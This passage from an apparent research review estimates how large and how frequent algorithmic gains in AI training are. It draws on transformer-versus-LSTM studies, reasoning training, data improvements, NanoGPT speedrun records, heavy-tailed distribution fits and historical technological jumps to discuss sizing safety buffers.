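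Such a long delay may be unlikely. Forethought also argue that scale makes these methods easier to find, because even a very poor implementation of a transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's compute. But laboratories often screen ideas in small experiments, where some scale-dependent methods do badly, so developers could overlook such a method for years. In tests on two sizes of small language model, Sanderson and colleagues found that the methods they had classed as compute-dependent made the smaller models worse, and that the harm disappeared only as the models grew.

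### Training models to reason

The most recent large gain came from training done after the main run. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. It learned this from examples of reasoning and from reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The extra training probably added less than 20% to the total compute.

Ho and Berg (2025), writing for Epoch AI, estimated the size of this gain. They collected benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier GPT models, whose training compute they could estimate, and fitted an S-shaped curve relating compute to score. They then used the curve to find how much training compute an ordinary GPT model would have needed to match o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about 9 times the compute used to train GPT-4o, the model that o1 was probably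 built on.

They repeated the exercise on two mathematics benchmarks and for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, treating it as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The estimated gains ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate around 10x. They think this may be larger than the gain from the transformer, at least on these benchmarks.

The estimate is rough for several reasons:

- Part of the gain comes from longer answers. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text as it did without. By Ho and Berg's reckoning, reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally.
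- Newer GPT models also had better algorithms and data, which makes the fitted curve too steep. The curve then needs less extra compute to reach o1's score, so the multiplier comes out too low.
- OpenAI and Anthropic have not confirmed which models are the right ones to compare.

The gain is also uneven across tasks. On about a tenth of the benchmarks examined, reasoning models did essentially no better than ordinary ones. These included GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. The biggest improvements came in mathematics and other subjects where a computer can check the answer, because checkable answers make it easy to reward success during training.

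Nobody has measured how this multiplier changes with training compute. Forethought expects it to grow, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and small models stop improving at a lower level of performance. If this is right, reasoning training would have looked like a failure on a model the size of GPT-2.

### Weak points in the reconstruction

The case that a few innovations dominate rests mainly on the transformer's 352x gain, which depends on a long extrapolation. The largest LSTM in the experiments had 20.5 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens of text per parameter, which takes about 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 estimate is for five orders of magnitude more compute. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, and the first author told Anson Ho that the project was short of compute. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*,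 a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho calls the extrapolation heroic and points out that scale dependence could itself vary with scale.

Small errors in the exponents have large effects at that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where they had data. The total for 2023 ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they changed the exponents without fixing the curves at that point, it ranged from 17x to 2,160,000x. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling supplied most of the gain in every version, so their share is more certain than the total.

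A weak LSTM would also inflate the result. The baseline was a single-layer network without later improvements to the design. Gundlach and colleagues found that a second layer made it worse and that dropout, a standard safeguard against overfitting, did not help. But researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and have hardly tried to scale LSTMs. With similar effort, they might have found settings that narrow the gap.

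However, the models processed only 128 tokens at a time, and transformers are especially good at using long passages. A test with longer passages would probably have shown a larger advantage.

The most serious omission from the 3,360x figure is the gain from better data, since every model in the experiments learned from the same web text. Gundlach and colleagues put that gain at no more than about 3x, based on a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. The same study claimed a 10x gain for its own new dataset.

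### Steady gains from better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) says he thinks recent gains came mostly from data. He argues from experience in the field and offers no measurements. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model released in 2025, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to a larger training set that fits the tested tasks much more closely. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply human-written training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers as far as he could tell.

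Data improvement of this kind has no obvious single breakthrough. Each year, developers filter web pages a little better, pay more experts to write examples, and generate more artificial text. If most progress comes from these gradual improvements, a buffer sized to average progress is safer than the transformer's history suggests.

To settle the matter, Millidge proposed training old and new designs on both old and new data, with compute held fixed. Patel and Han (September 2026) ran a version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They picked one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

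From 2019 to 2025, better data brought a gain of 12.0x (1.51x a year) and better recipes brought 3.7x (1.24x a year). Upgrading both at once brought about 15x (1.57x a year), while multiplying the separate gains would give 44x, so the two overlapped a good deal.

This experiment is the best direct evidence for the data account, but it doesn't contradict the transformer's importance. The oldest recipe tested is GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the largest step. The newest is OLMo 2, which doesn't use mixture-of-experts, and the experiment stops before reasoning training. Within those limits, a 3.7x gain from recipes fits well with the modest refinements Gundlach and colleagues measured.

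Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and would run short of material if developers kept only the best. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study cited by Forethought, goes further and claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, the 12x gain would shrink in large training runs while the transformer's advantage grew.

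Progress in data can also be uneven. The Pile was large and varied and improved on earlier collections in several ways, but it scored worse than its predecessor in Patel and Han's tests. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, can bring a sudden gain. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance for about 3% of its training compute. However, distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so a leading developer cannot use it to move past its own best model in the same way.

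### Fitting the accounts together

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, combines the two accounts. He thinks there was one very large improvement, the transformer, followed by perhaps another 10x from better learning algorithms between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year. He counts better data, methods for handling long texts and more efficient use of hardware as separate sources of progress. He says he is far from an expert on the subject, and he raised his estimate of the later gains from 3–5x to 10x after readers objected to an earlier draft.

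As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 seven years later at about one six-hundredth of the cost. He suggests that cheaper hardware could account for 6x, better learning algorithms for 5x, more efficient use of chips for 2.5x and better data for 8x. These numbers multiply to 600, but he chose them to show that his account was plausible and did not measure them.

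One reader objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six changes, while recent Chinese models use dozens of others, including a new optimizer called Muon that may give a 2x gain by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the paper covers only the period up to 2023. Another reader pointed out that Byrnes sets aside reasoning training because he doesn't consider it an efficiency gain. Reasoning training does meet the definition of a compute-equivalent gain, since it lets a smaller model match a larger one. At around 10x, it would equal everything that Byrnes allows for learning algorithms since 2018.

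Epoch AI also accepts both explanations but is not sure that together they are sufficient. Ho notes that capabilities kept improving over the year before his review, although training compute grew little. Scale-dependent innovations cannot easily explain that, because their benefits depend on growing compute. He therefore thinks better data is the more likely cause.

The share of the total gain that came in a single step therefore depends mostly on the transformer's true multiplier. A rough calculation can combine Patel and Han's estimate of 12x for data with Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of 3.7x for Chinchilla scaling and 2.6x for other changes. The studies cover different years and measure performance differently, so the results are only indicative.

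| Transformer's multiplier | Transformer's share of the log gain | Chinchilla scaling | Other changes | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 352x, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 55% | 12% | 9% | 23% |
| 9.6x, statistical fit | 32% | 19% | 14% | 35% |

If the high figure is right, the transformer contributed more than everything else combined. If the low figure is right, data contributed slightly more than the transformer, but the transformer still accounts for about a third of the gain. Even then, a 9.6x step is larger than the 6x buffer Anthropic planned in 2023. Training LSTMs and transformers with a thousand times more compute would show which figure is more accurate, and Ho recommends running such experiments at larger scales.

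## How the sizes of training improvements are distributed

The transformer and reasoning training are famous because their effects were so large, so they cannot show how often large effects occur. Estimating that requires a collection that also includes ordinary improvements. The best public one comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. In under two years, contestants made training about 30 times as fast, and no single record increased the speed by more than a factor of 1.5. Accounts from laboratories and the research literature include much larger gains, but these accounts are vaguer or more selective.

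### The speedrun's records

The contest started from code published by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which trained a 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2 in 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants must reach a loss of 3.28 using the same chips and the same stream of web text, but they can change almost everything else. The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) require enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target at a significance level of 0.01.

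By March 2026, according to METR, 36 contributors had set 77 records and brought the time down to 1.43 minutes. Each record's speed-up is the previous record time divided by the new one. The organisers changed the timing rules after record 21. Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, a later copy of the list, gives that record as 3.014 minutes under the new rules and newer software, up from 2.933. Corrected for this increase, the total speed-up is about 32x.

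| Record | Main changes | Minutes, before and after | Speed-up | Share of total log gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Padded embeddings, new activation function, zero initialisation, normalised attention | 22.3 → 15.2 | 1.47x | 11% |
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding of positions | 45 → 31.4 | 1.43x | 10% |
| 12 | FlexAttention, a faster way to compute attention over long passages | 7.2 → 5.03 | 1.43x | 10% |
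| 9 | Extra skip connections, momentum warm-up, capped outputs | 10.8 → 8.2 | 1.32x | 8% |
| 3 | Muon, a new optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 | 1.26x | 7% |

The largest step accounted for 11% of the total logarithmic gain, the largest five for 46% and the largest ten for 62%. The sixth to tenth steps ranged from 1.16x down to 1.09x. All ten come from the first 23 records. The other 54 records together gave only 2.1x, an average of about 1.4% each, so it is unlikely that any of them belongs in the top ten. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen improvements from part of that later period and estimates that the best saved 4 seconds, less than 3% of the training time.

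About an eighth of the steps accounted for more than 60% of the progress, but no single step would have come close to using up a 6x buffer.

### One idea or several

These shares depend on what counts as one step. Record 5, the largest step in the contest, combined four changes, so it may not contain any large idea. Contestants introduced Muon in record 3, improved it in record 4, and spread its extra work across the eight chips in record 6. Together these three records brought a 1.63x improvement, which would make Muon the largest innovation in the contest if it were counted as one step.

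The contest's second track uses a 350-million-parameter model, which Karpathy's code took 5.8 hours to train. In January 2025 Jordan scaled up the code from the small track and trained the model in 29.3 minutes, an 11.9x improvement in one record. The next six records each improved on the previous one by 1% to 5%. Jordan's record accounts for 93% of the total speedup across the list, measured on a logarithmic scale.

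That step carried over improvements that had produced nineteen separate records on the small track over seven months, and it added almost nothing new. Someone who saw only the second list would conclude that progress depends on rare breakthroughs. A developer that saves up its improvements for the next large model would also see many small discoveries as one big jump.

### Deep ideas and large gains

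METR also sorted the records by originality, with help from an AI coding tool, from shallow (such as changing a setting or upgrading a library) through moderate and deep to breakthrough (a new research contribution that others widely adopted). Shallow and moderate changes together produced 21x of the 31x gain METR counts, or 89% on a log scale. METR's example of a breakthrough is Muon, which has since been used in large Chinese models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Yet record 3, which introduced Muon, brought a gain of only 1.26x.

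Techniques taken directly from papers or libraries brought a 6.7x improvement, adaptations of existing work 3.0x, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6x. The first twenty records came mostly from catching up with published research, and Muon was the only invention among them. A third of the later records were inventions, but by then the code was so well tuned that even original ideas brought little improvement.

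Although the sorting is subjective, the sizes are objective, and originality predicted them poorly. Upgrading to a new version of PyTorch, the software the code runs on, brought a 1.09x gain, more than most of the inventions did. A developer therefore can't rely on how clever an idea looks to recognise a large gain in advance.

### Training time and training compute

The contest measures time, while buffers and multipliers are measured in arithmetic operations. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* used AI tools to estimate the operations behind each record. It found that changes that save only time, such as keeping the chips busier, brought only about 1.1x over the whole contest. That seems low, because the PyTorch upgrade and a switch to lower-precision numbers alone brought about 1.15x, but other changes may have used the chips less efficiently and cancelled part of the gain. Either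 way, most of the speed-up came from doing less arithmetic.

Whether the gains carry over to large models is less certain. Jordan scaled the October 2024 version up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on a common-sense benchmark for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's code. That is a 2.5x reduction in cost, whereas the same version ran about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline on the small model. Jordan agrees that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* found no clear case of an innovation whose benefit grows strongly with compute, and suggests that some of the gains may come from over-tuning to the contest.

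### Multipliers in a frontier laboratory

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly discovers many "compute multipliers". He said they frequently find small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and "every once in a while very large ones (~10x)".

A 10x discovery has the same effect as about thirteen small ones combined, or a little over three medium ones. Amodei guessed that the overall rate was around 4x a year. A company could reach that rate with eight small discoveries a year, or with one 10x discovery every twenty months and no others. He didn't say how many discoveries of each size there were, so his description fits anything between these extremes.

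Amodei's categories are also broader than algorithmic progress, since they include running a model more efficiently on its hardware. But he lists reasoning training separately from the multipliers, as a change of paradigm in which developers begin to scale something new, so his 10x class leaves out one of the clearest recent examples of a large gain. He was arguing for export controls and wanted to show that the Chinese company DeepSeek had stayed on the existing trend, but that argument didn't require him to exaggerate the 10x class. His description is the closest thing to an insider's account of the size distribution.

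### Multipliers after the main training run

In a 2023 survey of post-training techniques, Davidson and colleagues calculated much larger multipliers from published results, without running experiments of their own. Many of those techniques are now standard, so the survey is mainly useful as a record of how large such gains could be.

Their summary gives multipliers for fourteen techniques or combinations. The median is about 21x when each is measured on its best benchmark. Twelve lie between 6x and 67x, and the other two are above 2,000x and above 3,900x. Eleven of the figures are lower bounds, because the published results showed only that a small model with the technique beat some larger model without it.

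The highest figure is for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions using human ratings. Scaling up the plain model would have required over 3,900 times the compute to make raters like its answers as much. But the training specifically rewarded pleasing raters. The gain was above 130x on three other benchmarks and zero on many. Retrieving similar passages from a database gave a 43x gain on one text collection and almost none on two others.

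A multiplier can also be huge because extra compute barely helps. If a model ten times larger scores only slightly better on a test, any technique that noticeably improves the score will seem equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. Davidson and colleagues extrapolated from a few data points on a hard mathematics benchmark and estimated that fine-tuning plus a vote among many answers was equivalent to using 1.2 million times as much compute. They called some of these results implausibly high and attributed this to the extrapolation.

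This collection also bundles some techniques together. Six techniques for improving DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode gave a combined gain of about 6x, or 1.35x each if they contributed equally. The survey shows that gains above 10x on a particular task were common in the early years of post-training. A gain on one task may be enough to matter for a buffer against one dangerous ability, but these results are weak evidence about how often a single discovery improves a whole model by more than 10x.

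### Heavy tails in multipliers and in logarithms

A simple way to describe such a collection is to ask how quickly larger multipliers become rarer. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a multiplier M exceeds x is

P(M > x) = x^(−a)

for any x above 1. A larger exponent a means a thinner tail. A multiplier ten times as large is 10^a times as rare.

| Exponent a | Above 2x | Above 6x | Above 10x | Mean multiplier |
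|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 10% | infinite |
| 2 | 25% | 2.8% | 1% | 2x |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 100 million | 1.14x |

A power law with an exponent of 2 is a reasonable reading of Amodei's description. With that exponent, 69% of discoveries exceed 1.2x, 25% exceed 2x, and 1% exceed 10x. The first 23 speedrun records fit an exponent of about 8.

These distributions are heavy-tailed when measured in compute. When a is 2, a quarter of the discoveries that exceed 6x also exceed 12x, and a quarter of those that exceed 60x also exceed 120x. When a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so the average of a sample jumps whenever a new record multiplier is added.

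The logarithm behaves much better. Let Y = ln M. M exceeds e^y exactly when Y exceeds y, so

P(Y > y) = e^(−ay)

This is an exponential distribution with mean 1/a, which is finite for every exponent. The average over many discoveries stabilizes quickly, which is one more reason trends fitted to logarithms look smooth.

Buffers should be sized on a log scale because gains multiply, so each discovery uses up an amount of buffer equal to the logarithm of its multiplier. Using the mean multiplier overstates the typical total. With an exponent of 2, the mean is 2x and ten discoveries multiply to 1,024x on average, but a few extreme cases pull that average up. Adding the mean logarithms gives a more typical total of 148x.

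Widening a buffer also helps more when the tail is milder. At a Pareto exponent of 2, widening a buffer from 6x to 36x, which doubles its width on the log scale, cuts the share of discoveries that exceed it from 1 in 36 to 1 in 1,296. Doubling the width would help far less if the logarithms of the discovery sizes had a Pareto tail.

Taking logarithms doesn't change the probability of any discovery, including a 10x step, and an exponential tail is still much thicker than a bell curve's.

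### Pareto or lognormal

The main alternative is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the multiplier follows a bell curve. Its tail at first resembles a Pareto tail, then falls faster and faster. Since every record is an improvement, a simple version uses only the upper half of a bell curve centred on 1x. This version and the Pareto distribution each have one adjustable number, and both can be fitted to the 22 speed-ups among the first 23 records.

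| Speed-up | Share of the 22 steps | Pareto fit | Lognormal fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.1x | 41% | 47% | 57% |
| Above 1.2x | 23% | 23% | 28% |
| Above 1.4x | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| Above 2x | none | 1 in 260 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Above 6x | none | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 2×10^25 |

The Pareto curve fits slightly better. It predicts that the largest step supplies 17% of the logarithmic gain in this part of the list, the largest five 55% and the largest ten 80%. The actual shares are 14%, 59% and 79%. But the data are only about twice as likely under the Pareto curve as under the lognormal one, which is hardly any evidence for the Pareto. A lognormal curve with a freely chosen centre could match the Pareto even more closely.

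The two fits nearly agree at 1.2x but differ by a factor of about 10^19 at 6x. No observation is close enough to 6x to show which fits better there. More records would help identify the shape of the middle of the distribution, but estimates for the far end would still be extrapolations.

A small sample may contain no large steps even when large steps are possible. If the sizes of a laboratory's discoveries followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, the laboratory would have an 80% chance of seeing nothing above 10x in its first 22 discoveries. If it estimated the exponent from those 22, the typical error would be about 0.4 in either direction, so its estimate of the chance that a given discovery exceeds 10x would typically range from 0.4% to 2.7%.

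The distribution of speedrun improvements also changed over time. If one Pareto curve described all 77 records, the ten largest steps should have supplied about 39% of the gain, but they supplied 62%. Steps were larger early on, when the code was still catching up with known research. They may also be larger after a change of paradigm. Amodei wrote in 2025 that reasoning training was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. Large steps may therefore come in clusters, and a developer that fits a curve to a period of small steps would underestimate them.

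### Gains missing from the lists

A list of records leaves out every idea that failed. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how a group of Yale students tested a couple of dozen ideas for the speedrun. About a third failed in the first run. The one idea that led to a record attempt cut the time from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds, a gain of 0.7%. METR warns of the same bias in reports of AI systems improving training code, since successes are far more likely to become public.

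Failed ideas use up none of a buffer, so a complete list of successes would give the right number of large steps per year even if the failures went unrecorded. But forecasting the effect of a change in the amount of research requires the odds of success per attempt, which depend on the failures too. This matters because AI agents can now try thousands of ideas. In 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect released logs of about 10,000 speedrun runs by agents. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed human records to keep improving. Agents like these would add many small steps and few large ones, although later models may differ.

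The contest also filters out some ideas that could be valuable elsewhere. Several of the optimizers that djdumpling describes failed because they need more than the roughly 1,500 training steps in a speedrun to warm up, including one that averages over tens of thousands of steps. A long training run at a large laboratory would have enough steps to test such methods fairly. The rules exclude other gains. In January 2025 one contestant reached 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.99, by changing how the text is split into tokens. The organisers called the result very interesting but left it off the list because contestants may not change the tokens.

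A more serious gap in public collections is the absence of secret methods. Large developers publish few details of their training and have the strongest reason to hide their most valuable discoveries, so the collections may be missing the largest multipliers. Research papers, on the other hand, overstate the sizes of improvements, because researchers tend to choose benchmarks on which their technique does well.

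The contest's design caused the largest omission. Everyone started in 2024 from a small transformer of fixed size and worked toward a fixed target loss. The list could not include the switch to the transformer, which had already happened, or reasoning training, which improves answers to hard problems and is not meant to lower the loss on web text. Both brought gains of around 10x or more, yet under the Pareto fit a step above 10x should occur about once in 100 million improvements.

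The exponent of 8 therefore describes refinement within one paradigm and doesn't measure how often paradigms change. Fitting a single curve to both kinds of progress would not solve this, because the hundreds of small refinements would far outweigh the handful of paradigm changes. The two kinds need separate estimates, but language models have gone through too few paradigm changes to estimate the second.

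## Sudden jumps in other technologies and in older algorithms

Other technologies have much longer records than language models, so they provide more examples of large steps, which AI research has produced only a few times. These records can show whether large steps are a normal part of technical progress and whether some fields have more of them, but they can't give the odds that the next AI discovery will bring a 10x gain. Older kinds of software offer the closest comparisons because researchers often measured their gains on fixed hardware.

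### Jumps measured in years of progress

The broadest collection of sudden jumps is *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which the research group AI Impacts published in 2015 and kept expanding until 2020. For each technology, its researchers chose a measure such as the longest bridge span, extended the past trend, and worked out how many years early each new record arrived. In their example, a measure rises by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, so the new record arrived 95 years early. They called a jump large if the record arrived at least 100 years early, and robust if they judged that it clearly broke with the past trend.

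Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives rose from 0.5 to nearly 2 times that of the same weight of TNT, or about 0.1% a year. The first nuclear weapons reached 4,500 times. At the old rate, that increase would have taken almost 7,000 years. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) suggests several possible reasons for the jump, including a new source of energy, an enormous budget, and the minimum mass of material needed for a chain reaction.

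The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner and about 350 years ahead of the trend. Aircraft had been getting faster for years. According to Grace, the Wright brothers' 1903 plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, so if it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. Aircraft couldn't set an Atlantic record until their range reached 1,600 miles, and by then they were far faster than ships. A dangerous AI ability could appear just as suddenly if it needs several skills and one of them has lagged behind the others.

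| Event | Measure | Compared with the previous record | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power per weight of explosive | 2,400x | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 35x | about 500 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 32x | about 2,100 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a passenger | 4.1x | about 350 |
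| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 2.7x | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | 1.9x | about 130 |

The last two columns often differ on how large a jump was. The George Washington Bridge less than doubled the record span, but it counts as a large jump because bridge spans had grown so slowly. In a field that improves quickly, a much bigger multiple may equal only a few years of progress. A safety buffer is a multiple, so a jump's size in years can be a misleading guide to whether it would exceed the buffer.

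### The limits of the base rate

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps worth at least ten years of progress, 39 of them large. Only ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust, and 32% of the trends contained at least one such jump. On average, these jumps accounted for 16% of a trend's progress on a log scale. They occurred about once per trend per thousand years.

These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They started from about ninety suggested technologies that might have changed abruptly, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, and mostly pursued the promising ones. They describe the result as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a rougher count, starting from 50 technologies. It finds 12 with big jumps, and its guess is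 that a third of those would prove large and robust on closer study. That would be 4 in 50, or 8%, and even this may be too high.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve researchers fit to the earlier data. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes were growing exponentially, it was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But warship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, and if that curve is the right one, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

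Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but around the time of the 1987 jump the rate increased to 5.7 degrees a year. If the pattern holds up and AI progress behaves the same way, a discovery that uses up most of a buffer may also mark the start of faster growth, when the developer has little of the buffer left.

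Narrow measures also jumped more often than broad ones. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while trends in all other measures averaged 0.7. This fits the concern that one dangerous skill could jump while a general measure like test loss barely changes, although ship size is a distant analogy for AI skills.

### Smooth software trends with large steps

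AI Impacts included two AI trends, image recognition around the time of AlexNet and the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. Both contained jumps equal to a few years of progress, but neither contained a jump of ten years or more. In a fast-moving field, a few years of progress can exceed a 6x buffer.

Chess is the clearer example. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points (the standard measure of playing strength) a year for four decades, perhaps half of that from better hardware. Progress looked smooth until the last few years of the data. On a ratings list that kept hardware constant, the best program was 256 points stronger than the 2006 leader. Nearly all of that gain came in one jump around 2008, from a new version of a program called Rybka. A rule of thumb from chess forums is that doubling processor speed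 adds about 60 points. By that rule, 256 points equal about a 19x increase in processor speed, and any jump above 155 points exceeds 6x. The conversion is crude, and it applies to the compute needed to play, not to train, but a trend that AI Impacts classed as continuous probably contained a step bigger than 6x.

Better measurements exist for CPLEX, a commercial program for mixed integer programming, which covers planning problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. Bixby (2012) reports running twelve versions of CPLEX on identical machines, using 1,892 real-world problems. Speed improved more than 29,000-fold from the first version in 1991 to the last in 2007, or about 1.9x a year. One version, released in 1998, was more than 10 times as fast as the one before it, and an earlier version was nearly 5.5 times as fast as its predecessor. Those two of the eleven upgrades supplied 39%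 of the total gain on a log scale.

For the 1998 version, the CPLEX team set out to add as many existing ideas as it could. Researchers had published useful ones for some thirty years, but commercial developers had used almost none of them, so the version didn't depend on a new discovery. Bixby thinks leading researchers would have called the result impossible beforehand. At the program's average pace, a 10x step equals about three and a half years of progress, so it would have fallen well short of AI Impacts' ten-year cutoff.

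He also describes linear programming, a simpler kind of planning problem. In the 1980s, after nearly 40 years of work, most experts thought the main method could not be improved much further. From 1988 to 2004, better algorithms made CPLEX about 3,300 times as fast on these problems, and then progress almost stopped. Recent progress was a poor guide to future progress both before and after this speedup.

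Individual tasks can also improve much more than the average. Grace studied contests for SAT solvers, programs that check whether a logical formula can be true. After two years, 189 problems took an average of 35% less time. The ratio of the new time to the old one was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, apart from a few problems that took much longer. If the spread were perfectly even, one problem in six would be solved more than six times as fast, and the speedups would follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. Some of this spread is noise, since a solver may get lucky on one problem. But an evaluation for one dangerous ability is more like a single problem than like the average of 189.

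### Algorithm families

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson assembled a much larger collection from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They grouped algorithms into 113 families, each for solving one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted an improvement when a new algorithm reduced the family's time complexity, meaning how fast the number of steps grows with the size n of the problem. For a million items, an algorithm that takes about n² steps needs a trillion steps, while one that takes n log n needs about 20 million and is therefore 50,000 times as fast.

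The families differ so much that an average across all of them would describe very few. Nearly half hardly improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because an early method took exponentially many steps and a later one did not. For problems with a million items, the median family improved by 15% a year.

Sherry and Thompson contrast the smooth progress of hardware with the "large, but infrequent" improvements of algorithms. The average algorithm family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Some improvements came close together. In 1971 Donald Knuth cut the time for building optimal binary search trees from exponential to n³, and two other researchers cut it to n log n in the same year.

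Part of this lumpiness comes from counting only changes in time complexity as improvements. Rewriting a program to run twice as fast doesn't change its time complexity, so ordinary tuning never appears in the data. Even a small change in complexity, from n^2.9 to n^2.8, makes an algorithm 4x faster for a million items. A study that included tuning would find many more small steps between the large ones.

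The gains also grow with the size of the problem. Improvements in nearest-neighbour search, which finds the closest match to a given item, produce a 15-fold gain when searching a hundred items and a gain of about 4 million-fold when searching a hundred million. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM similarly grows with scale. The largest jumps in the collection are less relevant to AI because they replaced methods that were hopelessly slow on large problems, while modern training methods already work at enormous scale.

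### The value of patents and innovations

Economists have mostly measured the size of innovations by their financial returns. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, report that the top 10% of innovations in their samples accounted for between 48% and 93% of total returns. If the returns followed a Pareto distribution, these shares would imply exponents of about 1.5 and 1.03, respectively.

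With exponents between 1 and 2, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, so the average of a sample settles very slowly as the sample grows, and one new success can change it a lot. Scherer and Harhoff conclude that even a large portfolio of projects leaves an investor with substantial risk. A developer that estimates its future pace from its past discoveries would have a similar problem if those discoveries varied this much in size.

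The exact shape of the tail is harder to establish. Patent values look lognormal over most of their range, but very valuable patents are more common than a lognormal curve predicts. The tail is also heavier for financial returns than for citations from later patents, so how uneven innovation looks depends on the measure.

Money is a poor measure of the size of a technical improvement, because a product that is slightly better than its rivals can take most of the market. If compute multipliers had the same exponents as these returns, between 7% and 16% of improvements would exceed 6x, but none of the 77 NanoGPT speedrun records exceeded 1.5x. The patent data support the idea that a few innovations matter far more than the rest, but their exponents shouldn't be used to size a buffer.

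### Hanson's case against lumpy AI progress

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for years that AI progress is unlikely to be unusually lumpy. He was responding to the fear that one AI project could suddenly leap ahead of everyone else. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, contains most of the argument, which has five steps:

1. One project can get far ahead of the world only if AI progress arrives in unusually few, large pieces.
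2. Innovation usually consists of many small improvements and a few bigger ones. Hanson's example is the performance of the best locomotive since about 1800, which rose fairly smoothly, with the biggest jumps making up a small part of the total.
3. A big idea usually needs many small complementary ideas before it works well, which spreads out its effect.
4. Citations suggest that academic fields are about equally lumpy. When researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, most fields follow nearly the same curve.
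5. If AI research were much lumpier than other research, its citations should be more concentrated too. Without such evidence, the best guess is that AI resembles other fields.

Hanson accepts that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a sudden jump, but he thinks it was no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. In the same conversation, he said human-level AI was at least a century away. That forecast now looks far too slow, but his argument about jumps doesn't depend on it.

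The second step is well supported. Most of the speedrun's records were small, and even in AI Impacts' hand-picked trends, large robust jumps accounted for only about a sixth of the progress. The fourth and fifth steps are weaker. Most fields share a citation curve, but that curve is highly skewed, so a field with ordinary citation patterns can still have a few papers that matter far more than the rest.

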